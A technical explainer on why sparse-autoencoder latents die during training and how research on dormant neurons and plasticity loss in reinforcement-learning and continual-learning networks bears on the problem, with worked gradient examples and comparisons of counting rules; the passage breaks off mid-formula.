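# Dead latents in sparse autoencoders and what plasticity-loss research says about them

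## What dead latents and dormant neurons are

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. Ideally, each hidden unit of the SAE, called a latent, picks out one such part. In practice, many latents are dead, meaning that they don't activate on any input, add nothing to the output, and get no training signal that could change this. Researchers who work on game-playing agents, and on networks that have to keep learning for a long time, have studied a similar failure, in which neurons become inactive (dormant neurons) while the network becomes worse at learning (plasticity loss). Their work is older than most work on SAEs and has produced a range of remedies, so researchers with many dead latents have reason to ask how much of it applies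 to SAEs.

### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation vector. If the list has 512 numbers, the vector is a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space.

Reading such a vector one number, or neuron, at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. On this account, a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, called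 a feature, and stores more features than the space has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because the angles are not exact, features interfere with each other, and an active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too. This interference is low if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

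Elhage and colleagues trained one toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with three features. Each feature is represented by a unit vector, and the three vectors lie in a plane at 120° to each other, so the inner product of any two is −½. If only the first feature is active, with strength t, the inner products of the resulting vector with the three unit vectors are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative values to zero recovers the strength of each feature exactly. If all three features are active with equal strength, they cancel and give the zero vector,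 which is also the result when no feature is active, so no method can tell the two cases apart from the vector alone.

Undoing superposition therefore requires more directions than the space has dimensions. Principal component analysis and similar standard methods return at most one direction per dimension. Dictionary learning can return many more. It looks for a large set of directions, called the dictionary, such that a weighted sum of just a few of them approximates any given activation vector. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries. It is still a hypothesis that real language models store their concepts in superposition, and even if they do, a learned direction is not guaranteed to be one the model uses.

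### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a cheap way to learn such a dictionary. Given an activation vector x, it first computes one number for each latent, the pre-activation:

p = W(x − b) + c

Row i of the matrix W is the encoder direction of latent i, written wᵢ below. The vector b is a bias that all latents share, and c holds one further constant for each latent. A sparsity step σ then sets most of the pre-activations to zero, and a decoder adds up what remains:

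z = σ(p),  x̂ = Dz + b

Column i of D is the decoder direction dᵢ, the entry that latent i contributes to the dictionary. A latent fires on an input if its zᵢ is above zero. Training adjusts W, D, b and c, while the language model stays fixed, so as to minimise the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

which is the squared reconstruction error plus, in some designs, a penalty S on activity with weight λ. Three choices of σ and S are common.

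The original choice, used by Bricken and colleagues, was the rectified linear unit (ReLU) with an L1 penalty. The ReLU keeps positive pre-activations and replaces negative ones with zero, so zᵢ = max(0, pᵢ), and the penalty S is the sum of all the zᵢ. Because S depends on how strongly latents fire as well as on how many do, it pushes every activation below the value that would best reconstruct the input. Halving the activations and doubling the lengths of the decoder directions would also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each dᵢ at one, or by multiplying each zᵢ in the penalty by the length of dᵢ, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) does.

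*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) brought TopK to language models. TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty because k directly fixes the number of active latents. Implementations usually also apply a ReLU, which sets any negative pre-activations to zero.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θᵢ. The latent outputs its pre-activation pᵢ unchanged if pᵢ exceeds θᵢ, and zero otherwise. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) combined JumpReLU with an L0 penalty, which counts the active latents. That count does not change when a threshold moves by a tiny amount, so its ordinary derivative is zero and gradient descent cannot use it to train the threshold. They substituted an approximate derivative that is nonzero only while the pre-activation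 lies in a narrow window around the threshold. On the language model Gemma 2 9B, the resulting SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs at the same sparsity.

Many papers call latents "features", but a latent is part of the SAE, whereas a feature is something in the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which a latent corresponds to something the model represents and uses, rather than being an artefact of SAE training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use "faithful" in a weaker sense, to mean that the reconstruction error is small. A small error does not imply that the latents correspond to features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly, with a latent for each direction in the space, and reveal no structure. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The lowest is that the feature's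 value leaves some trace in the activations. Higher levels include the claims that the model still behaves normally when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and that changing the feature changes behaviour in the expected way. The highest is that an account in terms of features predicts behaviour it was not fitted to.

### Why a silent unit stays silent

Training changes each weight in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. For the encoder direction of latent i in a ReLU SAE, the chain rule splits the gradient on one input into three factors:

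∂L/∂wᵢ = (∂L/∂zᵢ) · (∂zᵢ/∂pᵢ) · (x − b)

The first factor is −2dᵢ·(x − x̂) + λ if dᵢ has length one. It measures whether the loss would rise or fall if the latent fired more strongly. The middle factor is the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 if pᵢ is positive and 0 if it is negative. The whole product is therefore zero on any input that leaves the latent off, even if firing would have lowered the loss. If every input leaves it off, the average over the data is zero too. The gradient for the latent's constant cᵢ contains the same slope, so it is also zero. The gradient for the decoder direction is −2zᵢ(x − x̂) plus, in the version without fixed lengths, a penalty term that also contains zᵢ. This gradient is zero as well, because zᵢ is zero when the latent is off.

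Suppose a latent has w = (−0.1, 0.5) and d = (0, 1), all biases are zero, λ is 0.1, and the data consist of three inputs, (10, 1), (10, 0) and (10, −1). The pre-activations are −0.5, −1 and −1.5, so the latent always outputs zero. If the other latents reconstruct (10, 1) as (10, 0), the error is (0, 1), which is the direction this latent could add. The first factor is then −2 + 0.1 = −1.9, so the loss would fall if the latent fired. But the gradient is −1.9 × 0 × (10, 1) = (0, 0), so the latent's weights don't change.

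Starting the first weight at −0.02 instead of −0.1 lets the latent learn. Its pre-activation on (10, 1) is then 0.3, so it fires and the error shrinks to (0, 0.7). The gradient is (−1.4 + 0.1) × 1 × (10, 1) = (−13, −1.3). One step of gradient descent on this input, at a learning rate of 0.001, changes the weights to (−0.007, 0.5013) and raises the pre-activation to about 0.43.

Latents can get stuck at zero in the same way under the other two sparsity rules, TopK and JumpReLU, which require more than a positive pre-activation for a latent to activate. A TopK latent may have a positive pre-activation on every input but never rank among the k largest, so its output and gradient are always zero. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, call this dead-by-TopK, and use dead-by-ReLU for latents whose pre-activation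 is never positive. If a JumpReLU latent's pre-activation stays well below its threshold, training can't lower the threshold either, because the approximate derivative is nonzero only in a window around it.

Other networks with ReLU units have the same problem. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), a review, quotes an early warning that gradient-based training will not adjust a ReLU unit that never activates to begin with. The warning comes from the paper that proposed the leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs. The leaky ReLU does not suit an SAE well, because a leaky latent would be slightly active on almost every input and the code would no longer be sparse.

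The argument covers only the unit's own weights. Its pre-activation can still change if something else does, and *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) notes that dead ReLU units are common at individual training steps but rarely stay dead throughout training. In a deep network, the earlier layers keep learning and can push a dead unit's inputs back into range. An SAE has no earlier layer to train, because x comes from a fixed model. A dead latent can still recover if reconstruction errors shift the shared bias b or, under TopK, if competing latents weaken. Simon and colleagues observed both kinds of recovery, though recovery through the bias can be extremely slow. In the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, the encoder does not subtract b, so changes in b cannot revive a latent.

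### Plasticity and dormant neurons

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward. Atari video games are a standard test. In many agents, a neural network estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The agent computes the network's training targets partly from the network's own estimates, so the targets shift as the network learns. The training data also shift, because the agent reaches different parts of the game as it improves.

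Continual learning means training one network on a stream of changing data or tasks without starting afresh each time. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on tasks drawn from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network had to learn to tell two classes apart, then two others, and so on for thousands of pairs. The tasks do not get harder, so falling accuracy on new pairs means that the network is getting worse at learning. Accuracy reached 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it had fallen to about that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. This loss of plasticity is different from forgetting, which concerns performance on old tasks.

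Plasticity, which declined in that experiment, is a network's ability to adapt to new data or new targets. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) defines plasticity loss by comparing the used network with a freshly initialised copy after both are trained on the same new task. The loss is the amount by which the used network's final error exceeds the fresh network's. This definition does not depend on the number of silent units.

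Dormant neurons are a possible explanation for plasticity loss. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call a neuron dormant if its average activation is at or below a small fraction τ of the average for its layer. With τ = 0, a dormant ReLU neuron is a dead one. With a larger τ, it may still fire weakly and get some gradient, so the zero-gradient argument does not strictly apply. In Atari agents, the share of dormant neurons rose steadily during training, and dormant neurons tended to stay dormant. Deleting them did not hurt the agents' scores. Klein and colleagues consider it unclear whether dormancy causes plasticity loss or is a symptom of it.

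### How many latents die

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues noticed that some units of their SAEs stopped firing during training, and they got better results by periodically giving those units new weights. The problem was much more visible in larger SAEs. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic production model, and counted a latent as dead if it did not fire over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% were dead in the SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in the one with 34 million, which left the largest with roughly 12 million live latents.

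A few weeks later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported up to 90% dead latents when they took no countermeasures. They held the dead share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 by starting the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents. Dead latents waste computation, and Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction was substantially worse with them.

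Simon and colleagues showed in 2026 that the problem still depends heavily on the model. With identical settings, including the same extra loss terms, they found almost no dead latents on GPT-2, an early language model, but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. In the protein model ESM3, the share ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the layer. If 70% of latents die, a dictionary of 32,000 entries can represent at most 9,600 concepts separately. The surviving latents may then have to represent more than one concept each, which would bring back the superposition that the SAE was meant to remove.

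Smaller recent studies also give mixed results. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which studies medical text retrieval, 29% of 9,216 latents were dead on embeddings from Google's Gemini at k = 64. Adding a loss term cut this to 0.4%. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial data with known features, found that a similar term did not prevent dead latents when very few latents were active per input, although some of the "dead" latents still fired occasionally.

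Latents and neurons may go silent for different reasons. When Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier on fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell over time, but when they kept reshuffling the labels, it rose. An SAE also has a fixed target, its own input, yet its latents still die. Sokar and colleagues also found that replacing the ReLU reduced dormancy only mildly, so the zero-gradient trap cannot be the only problem in their agents. On models such as AlphaFold3, Simon and colleagues found that most latents were dead before the first training step, before any ability to learn could have been lost. They attribute this to a large offset, meaning that the inputs lie far from zero compared with how much they vary.

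Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, found that raising this same offset left fewer units alive in Atari agents, image classifiers and SAEs on GPT-2. The experiments used small networks and three games, but they suggest that the two fields share at least one cause of unit death. A unit that never fires is stuck for the same reason in both, though it may not have become stuck in the same way.

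## Counting silent units, and what the count does not show

A latent is dead if it never fires on any input. Researchers can't test every input, so they run the SAE on a sample and count the latents that never fire. The measured share of dead latents therefore depends on the sample, and samples in published work range from 100,000 to 10 million tokens. Research on game-playing agents uses other rules, most of which also count units that fire weakly or rarely as inactive. Those rules can badly overcount inactive latents in an SAE, because even a good latent is silent almost all of the time.

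### How long a latent must stay silent

Gao and colleagues treated a latent as dead if it had not fired for 10 million tokens, and Templeton and colleagues used a sample of the same size. Simon and colleagues used 100,000 activation vectors held out from training. In the different types of model they tested, the share of dead latents levelled off by about that sample size, so a larger sample would have changed little. However, their SAEs on real models usually had 8,192 latents, and a larger dictionary has room for latents that fire much more rarely. Norton used 400,000 held-out tokens for SAEs on GPT-2, and *SynthSAEBench* used 1 million samples of artificial data.

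Simon and colleagues also kept a running count during training, in which they treated a latent as dead once it had gone 256,000 examples without firing. That is about 63 training steps at their usual batch size of 4,096. The running count can differ from the held-out count even for the same SAE, because the weights change over those steps and a latent that was silent under its old weights may fire under its current ones.

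The size of the sample matters most for rare latents. If a latent fires on a fraction p of tokens, independently from one token to the next, the chance that it stays silent for N tokens is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

The table gives this chance for two rare latents.

| Sample size | Used by | Fires on 1 token in 100,000 | Fires on 1 token in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Simon and colleagues, held-out | 37% | 90% |
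| 256,000 | Simon and colleagues, in training | 8% | 77% |
| 400,000 | Norton | 2% | 67% |
| 1 million | *SynthSAEBench* | below 0.01% | 37% |
| 10 million | Gao and colleagues; Templeton and colleagues | practically zero | below 0.01% |

In a sample of 100,000 tokens, more than a third of the latents that fire on 1 token in 100,000 would count as dead. The share is probably higher in real text, because a rare topic tends to fill one document and then not come up again for a long time. A dead share of 20% on 100,000 tokens is therefore a different result from 20% on 10 million.

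### Scores for weak and rare units

Studies of agents often count dormant neurons rather than strictly dead ones. Sokar and colleagues give neuron i the score

sᵢ = (average of |hᵢ| over the inputs) / (mean of these averages over all neurons in the layer)

where hᵢ is the neuron's activation. The scores in a layer average to 1, and a neuron is dormant if its score is at or below the threshold τ. They set τ to 0 when they studied how dormancy develops. In a first test of ReDo, their method of periodically giving dormant neurons new weights, they set it to 0.025. Most later tests used 0.1, because agents then performed better. A score below 0.1 is thus no proof that a neuron is useless.

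Norton counts live units under two other rules. Under the 0.01 rule, a unit is alive if its average output over a fixed set of game screens is above 0.01. Under the 1 percent rule, it is alive if its pre-activation is positive on at least 1% of the screens. The two rules gave the same count in 48 of 54 runs of the game Breakout. But in one group of Pong agents, 59 to 63 of the 64 units were alive under the 1 percent rule and 38 to 53 under the 0.01 rule.

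Even a comparison between two layers can depend on the rule for counting silent units. Norton compared the first two trained layers of Breakout agents under 15 rules. The first layer had lost more of its units under 12 of them, but the order reversed with high cut-offs on the average output. The choice of screens also affected the counts, which were higher on screens from an agent's own games than on screens from random play.

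For SAEs, a fixed dormancy-score cut-off such as 0.01 makes sense only if the decoder directions have a fixed length. Otherwise, rescaling a latent can move its score across the cut-off without changing the reconstruction.

Norton, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that activation-based scores lose statistical power in more complex architectures, and they propose a score based on the size of the gradients instead. He and Liu (2025), in *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count a neuron as silent only if both its output and its gradient are zero, arguing that a neuron with zero output may still be learning.

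In an SAE with the standard loss, their second condition, a zero gradient, changes nothing, because a latent that is off on every input has a zero gradient anyway. The condition matters when an extra loss term sends gradients to dead latents, because those latents would no longer count as silent even though they still add nothing to the reconstruction. A gradient-based count might then fall only because someone had added the extra term.

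### The same latent under different rules

Take an SAE with 8,192 latents and k = 64. Since 64 latents fire on each token, the average latent fires on 64/8,192 = 0.78% of tokens. This fraction is its density. Now take a latent that fires on 1 token in 100,000, and suppose that when it fires, its activation has the typical strength a. Its average activation over all tokens is 0.00001a, while the average for the layer is 0.0078a. Its dormancy score is

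0.00001a / 0.0078a ≈ 0.0013

The latent is dormant at τ = 0.025 and τ = 0.1, but not at τ = 0. It fires about 100 times in 10 million tokens, so it is alive by the standard of Gao and colleagues. It may represent a rare concept, such as a particular chemical compound. ReDo at either of the higher thresholds would give it new weights, and the SAE would lose that concept. At τ = 0.1, a latent of typical strength would keep its weights only if it fired more than once every 1,280 tokens.

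The score also depends on the width of the SAE. With 16 million latents and the same k, the average density is 0.0004%, so a latent that fires on 1 token in 100,000 scores 2.5, well above average. A latent that fires at the same rate in the small SAE counts as dormant.

The 1% rule is even less suitable. In the SAE with 8,192 latents, a latent of average density fires on less than 1% of tokens, so it counts as dead. Because only 64 latents fire on each token, at most 64/0.01 = 6,400 latents can reach 1%, however wide the SAE is. With 16 million latents, more than 99.9% would count as dead. The rule makes sense for the layers Norton designed it for, which have 64 ReLU units and nothing that forces most of them to be off.

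A dormancy score for SAEs would need to measure how strongly a latent fires separately from how often it fires. For strength, one could average each latent's activation over only the tokens on which it fires, and the rare latent above would then score about 1. For frequency, one should count firings in a stated sample that is large enough to include the rarest concept of interest. If a concept occurs on 1 token in a million, 10 million tokens contain about ten examples, while 100,000 tokens usually contain none.

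### Latents between dead and alive

In the very wide SAEs of Bricken and colleagues, most latents fired extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. These latents form the ultralow-density cluster, a separate group at the low end of a histogram of densities. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, Templeton, Batson and Henighan discuss what these latents are.

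In a replication, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda found that these latents had nearly identical encoder directions, while their decoder directions looked random. The same encoder direction appeared when Nanda trained with a different random seed. Nanda looked for a meaning for this direction in the texts that matched it and in the model's vocabulary, but found none. The shared direction is evidence against the idea that each latent stood for its own rare concept, because the encoder directions should then have differed.

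Templeton, Batson and Henighan found that these latents put almost all of their encoder weight on a few of the language model's neurons, which are weakly active across the whole dataset. Other latents put similar weight on those neurons, but also on neurons that respond to particular inputs. Anthropic attributes the cluster to the L1 penalty, which may have suppressed these latents before they learned a useful direction. A strict count of dead latents excludes any latent in the cluster that fires even once in the sample, although the cluster took up most of the SAE's capacity.

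The "dead" latents that still fire occasionally in *SynthSAEBench* are another in-between group. They occurred in SAEs with only about 15 active latents per input, and they fired at intervals much longer than the counting window. *SynthSAEBench* attributes this to the SAEs settling into poor solutions. The problem was worst in Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct the input both from the whole dictionary and from the first part alone.

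Density alone is therefore not enough to judge a rare latent. It helps to check whether the rare latents share an encoder direction and whether the inputs that activate each one have something in common. It also helps to publish the share of dead latents together with the full histogram of densities, where a cluster is visible.

A single total can also hide turnover. Simon and colleagues saw cases in which the number of dead latents stayed roughly level while some revived and others died. To follow individual neurons, Sokar and colleagues compared the set of currently dormant neurons with the set that was dormant earlier, dividing the number in both sets by the size of the smaller set. In He and Liu's agents, which choose the quality of streamed video, the number of neurons that never recovered after first falling silent was close to the total number of silent neurons, so there was little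 turnover.

### Dead units and performance in agents

Many researchers take a growing number of dormant neurons as a sign that a network is losing plasticity, and some evidence supports this. Sokar and colleagues trained an agent with many dormant neurons to imitate a better agent. Its performance worsened during this training, whereas a freshly initialised network kept improving. But the two networks differed in more than their dormant neurons, so the experiment does not show that dormancy was the cause.

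According to Norton, work by Lyle and colleagues (2023) showed that dead units are not a reliable sign that a network has lost plasticity. Norton also cites Kooi and colleagues (2024), who found that agents with fewer dormant units did not necessarily play better.

*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposed that the count instead measures how complex the task is. In its agents, the network's first layers, called the encoder, kept their random starting weights. In a version of Pong without random action repeats, only 1 to 3 of the next layer's 64 units were active, compared with 58 to 64 when the encoder was trained. Norton has since rejected the idea that such counts rank games by complexity, because the same game with the same random encoders could end with either 3 to 6 or 59 to 63 active units, depending on the offset.

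A count of live units is also of little use if the agent does not rely on those units. Norton tests this with a "silencing check", which sets the outputs of a trained agent's supposedly live units to zero and lets the agent play again. The score should fall to a low level fixed in advance, while silencing the supposedly dead units should make little difference. The agents passed in the first Breakout experiments and passed narrowly in the game Space Invaders. They failed in three other experiments, and Norton did not run the check on many of the other agents.

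One could run the same check on an SAE by setting groups of latents to zero and measuring the reconstruction error. Zeroing latents that are silent on the whole sample cannot change the error on that sample, because their outputs are already zero. The check would be more useful for rare latents, if one measures the error on the tokens where they fire. Removing a latent that fires on 1 token in 100,000 would barely change the average error over all tokens.

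Norton also deliberately raised the number of live units in agents with a random encoder by reducing the learning rate of the 64-unit layer alone. In Breakout, the median number of live units rose from 14.5 to 36 at one seventh of the usual rate, and to 43 at one forty-ninth. Repeated runs of the same encoder differed by at most 7 units, too little to explain the increase. Yet the agents with the lowest rate had a lower average score than any run without the reduction.

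In Pong, 34 to 41 units stayed alive at the lowest rate, compared with 3 to 6 at the usual rate. One of the six agents at the usual rate reached a score of zero, a tie with the opponent, within 50 million steps, but none of the agents at the lowest rate did.

A lower learning rate may slow learning by itself, so these results do not show that the additional live units were useless. Each encoder had only one run at each reduced rate, and Norton did not run the silencing check on these agents. Still, the count can rise without the agent getting better. An agent can also succeed with a low count, since earlier Pong agents with only 3 to 8 live units reached expert play after much longer training.

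There is some evidence that counting live units does help show how much usable capacity a network has, at least in small networks. Norton trained 420 of them to recognise handwritten digits, and their error on new images was more closely related to the number of live units than to layer width (R² of 0.69 against 0.59, both on a logarithmic scale).

### Dead latents and the quality of an SAE

For SAEs, the case against dead latents is more direct, because each one is an unused dictionary entry. But fewer dead latents do not guarantee a better dictionary. *SynthSAEBench* includes matching pursuit SAEs, which choose active latents one at a time, each time picking the one that best fits the remaining error. They had no dead latents and the most accurate reconstructions, but their latents matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs had the most trouble with dead latents, yet their latents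 matched the true features best overall. Their results got worse when few latents were active per input, apparently because of dead latents.

Simon and colleagues found something similar on the protein model ESM3. In an SAE trained without countermeasures, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of training. Normalising each activation vector first with LayerNorm reduced this to about 20%, but the resulting SAE recovered fewer known biological concepts than the one with 75% dead.

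The count may instead be informative about the network under study. For *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, DuPlessie (2026) trained 24 deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward of each action, to play Ms. Pacman. Their average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411. DuPlessie then trained an SAE with 2,048 latents and k = 50 on a 512-neuron layer of each network, and counted the latents that fired at least once in 2,500 games.

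Between 70% and 85% of the latents were dead, and 17 of the 24 SAEs had fewer live latents than the layer had neurons. The networks that played best tended to have a moderate number of live latents, while those with the fewest or the most tended to play badly. A quadratic curve fitted to the 24 points explained about a third of the variation in scores (R² = 0.332, p = 0.015).

DuPlessie suggests that the SAEs may be finding the "true" number of features the game requires, in which case the dead latents are surplus. Twenty-four networks with one SAE each are limited evidence for this. If the offset varied between the networks, it could also have changed the number of dead latents.

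The surviving latents were not especially sparse either. With 70% to 85% of the dictionary dead, the average live latent has to fire on 8% to 16% of inputs. DuPlessie considers latents unlikely to be interpretable if they fire on more than roughly 10% of inputs or fewer than about 0.1%. Because of the lower cutoff, DuPlessie is not worried that the dead count probably includes some very rare latents. That cutoff may be reasonable for a simple game, but in the language-model example above it would rule out a latent that fires 100 times in 10 million tokens.

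One of the live latents is also hard to reconcile with the surplus explanation. It fires on 0.56% of frames, in two different situations. In one it pushes the player up and to the right, towards a power-up, and in the other it keeps the player from turning left, away from a ghost that is worth points. The SAE had well over a thousand dead latents it could have used to represent the two situations separately, and DuPlessie does not know why it didn't.

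## Why networks lose plasticity, and which of those causes an autoencoder can have

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why networks become worse at learning, and dead units are only one of them. Most involve a training task that changes. An SAE has the same task throughout training, reconstructing the activations of a fixed model, so some of these explanations can't apply to it. Others can, because training on a fixed task may still involve targets with a large mean, very uneven gradients, or units that get no gradient at all.

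Klein and colleagues separate drivers, which are properties of the task or the algorithm (such as changing targets), from pathologies, which are the resulting states inside the network (such as dead units). An SAE can therefore have the same pathology as an agent without having the same driver.

### How much learning ability networks lose

In Dohare and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, according to an earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024).

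A second experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The network started with five classes and received five more at a time, always training on all the classes it had received so far. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it fell behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

Plasticity can also decline when the task stays the same. In a third experiment, a simulated ant learned to walk on ground with constant friction. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant.

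Dohare and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. Over the course of 800 tasks, up to 25% of the units died. The weights also grew, and the effective rank fell, meaning that fewer independent patterns made up the layer's activity. Because all three changed together, this experiment can't show which of them caused the loss of plasticity.

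### Changing targets

In a game-playing agent, both the inputs and the targets shift during training. Sokar and colleagues tried to separate their effects. In their image classifier, the number of dormant neurons jumped each time they reshuffled the labels. They then trained Atari agents on a fixed set of recorded games, so that the inputs could not drift, and dormant neurons still accumulated. When they also replaced the shifting targets with fixed random ones, the number of dormant neurons fell. They conclude that dormancy comes mainly from changing targets and that changing inputs are not a major source.

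Agents that made more gradient updates per step of play gained dormant neurons faster and played worse when the update rate was high.

Changing inputs may still harm a network in ways that don't show up in a count of dormant neurons. In *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) analyse an agent that trains on all of its past experience. After k rounds, the newest experience makes up only 1/k of the data. If the targets don't drift, the gradient at the start of each round shrinks in proportion to 1/k, and the agent adapts more and more slowly to new experience. An SAE usually trains on a shuffled stream of activations from the same distribution, so it doesn't accumulate outdated data.

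### Sudden and gradual change

Networks lose plasticity much faster when their targets change abruptly than when they change gradually. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained networks to memorise random labels for photographs and repeatedly replaced some share of the labels. They kept the total amount of relabelling the same, so networks with smaller changes had more of them. Replacing 1% of the labels at a time barely affected the networks' ability to learn, but replacing 10% at a time made it decline rapidly.

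They also looked at what happens just after all the labels change. The network is then confident in answers that are now wrong, and the fastest way to lower the loss is to become less confident about every image. This pushes a unit's pre-activation in the same direction on all inputs. Because the gradients are also unusually large, many units end up off for every input, and others on for every input. A ReLU unit that is always on still gets a gradient, but it acts linearly and adds little to what the network can represent. Some units recover later, once the gradients for different images become more varied.

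In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) compared abrupt and gradual task changes. When they switched abruptly between sets of random labels for MNIST, a network's training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. They then faded each set of labels into a uniform distribution and from there into the next set. Accuracy still declined when each transition took two large steps, but it stayed close to perfect when each took 50 small ones. They got a similar result with a small language model by gradually mixing in examples from the next task.

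Their explanation is that a small change to the task moves the loss surface only slightly, so gradient descent can follow the same minimum as it moves. The proof assumes that the surface around the minimum is bowl-shaped and that each change is a slight linear transformation of the weights. Real tasks may not meet these assumptions. Making task changes rarer doesn't have the same effect as making them smaller, since Dohare and colleagues still saw plasticity fall when they changed the pixel shuffle only once per million examples.

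### Targets with a large mean

Lyle and colleagues found that large targets can reduce a network's plasticity even if the targets don't change during initial training. They trained networks to predict random numbers from MNIST images, adding the same constant to every number. They then trained each network on new random numbers. The larger the original constant, the worse the network did, even if the new numbers averaged zero.

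The network appears to have represented the constant along a single direction in its features. That direction was so much stronger than the others that it dominated the gradients and made differences between images hard to learn. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values on each input to mean 0 and variance 1, reduced the damage but didn't remove it.

This may explain some results in agents. As an agent improves, its expected reward rises in every situation, and so does the mean of its targets. An SAE's targets are the activations themselves, so if a model's activations lie far from zero, the targets have a large mean from the first training step.

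### Growing weights and smaller effective steps

Weights tend to grow over long training, and large weights can be slow to change. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) describes one reason they can be slow under Adam, a widely used optimiser. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by an estimate of the gradient's usual size, so a typical step moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, changing a weight by 10% takes about 10 steps if the weight is 0.1 and about 1,000 steps if it is 10.

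Normalisation layers add a second reason. If a layer's output is normalised, multiplying its weights by ten leaves the output unchanged but makes the gradient ten times smaller. *SingularClip* (Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand, 2026) describes this using the effective learning rate, which is the learning rate divided by the length of the weight vector. This rate falls as the weights grow, even if the nominal learning rate is constant.

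In runs of 15 million steps, Lyle and colleagues found that weights grew in every architecture that lost plasticity. Penalising large weights, known as L2 regularisation, often helps. With this penalty, the ImageNet networks of Dohare and colleagues kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks. However, *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) notes that growing weights are only sometimes associated with plasticity loss and do not necessarily cause it.

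### Outdated optimiser statistics

Adam's estimates can also be wrong after a sudden change. Its step for each weight is

step = α · m / (√v + ε)

where α is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant. At the default settings, m moves 10% of the way towards the newest value at each step and v only 0.1%.

Suppose a weight's gradient has been close to zero for a long time and then jumps to a constant value G. On the first step, m is 0.1G and √v is about 0.032G, so the weight moves by 3.2 times the learning rate. The steps keep growing for about a dozen updates, peaking at 6.6 times the learning rate, then shrink as v continues to grow.

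Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) showed how destructive this can be in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to memorise random labels for MNIST images, then changed the labels. With Adam's default settings, training soon diverged and most of the ReLU units died. Increasing ε and letting v adapt faster prevented this. In this case the optimiser's behaviour caused the units to die, although the dead units would also have blocked later learning.

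### Loss of rank and curvature

A network can only learn a new task quickly if small changes to its weights can correct the errors it makes on that task. Prakash, He and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, work this out for a simplified ReLU network in which the on-off pattern of the units is fixed. The error on the new task splits into independent components. After K steps at learning rate η, the share of a component that remains is

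(1 − ημ)^K

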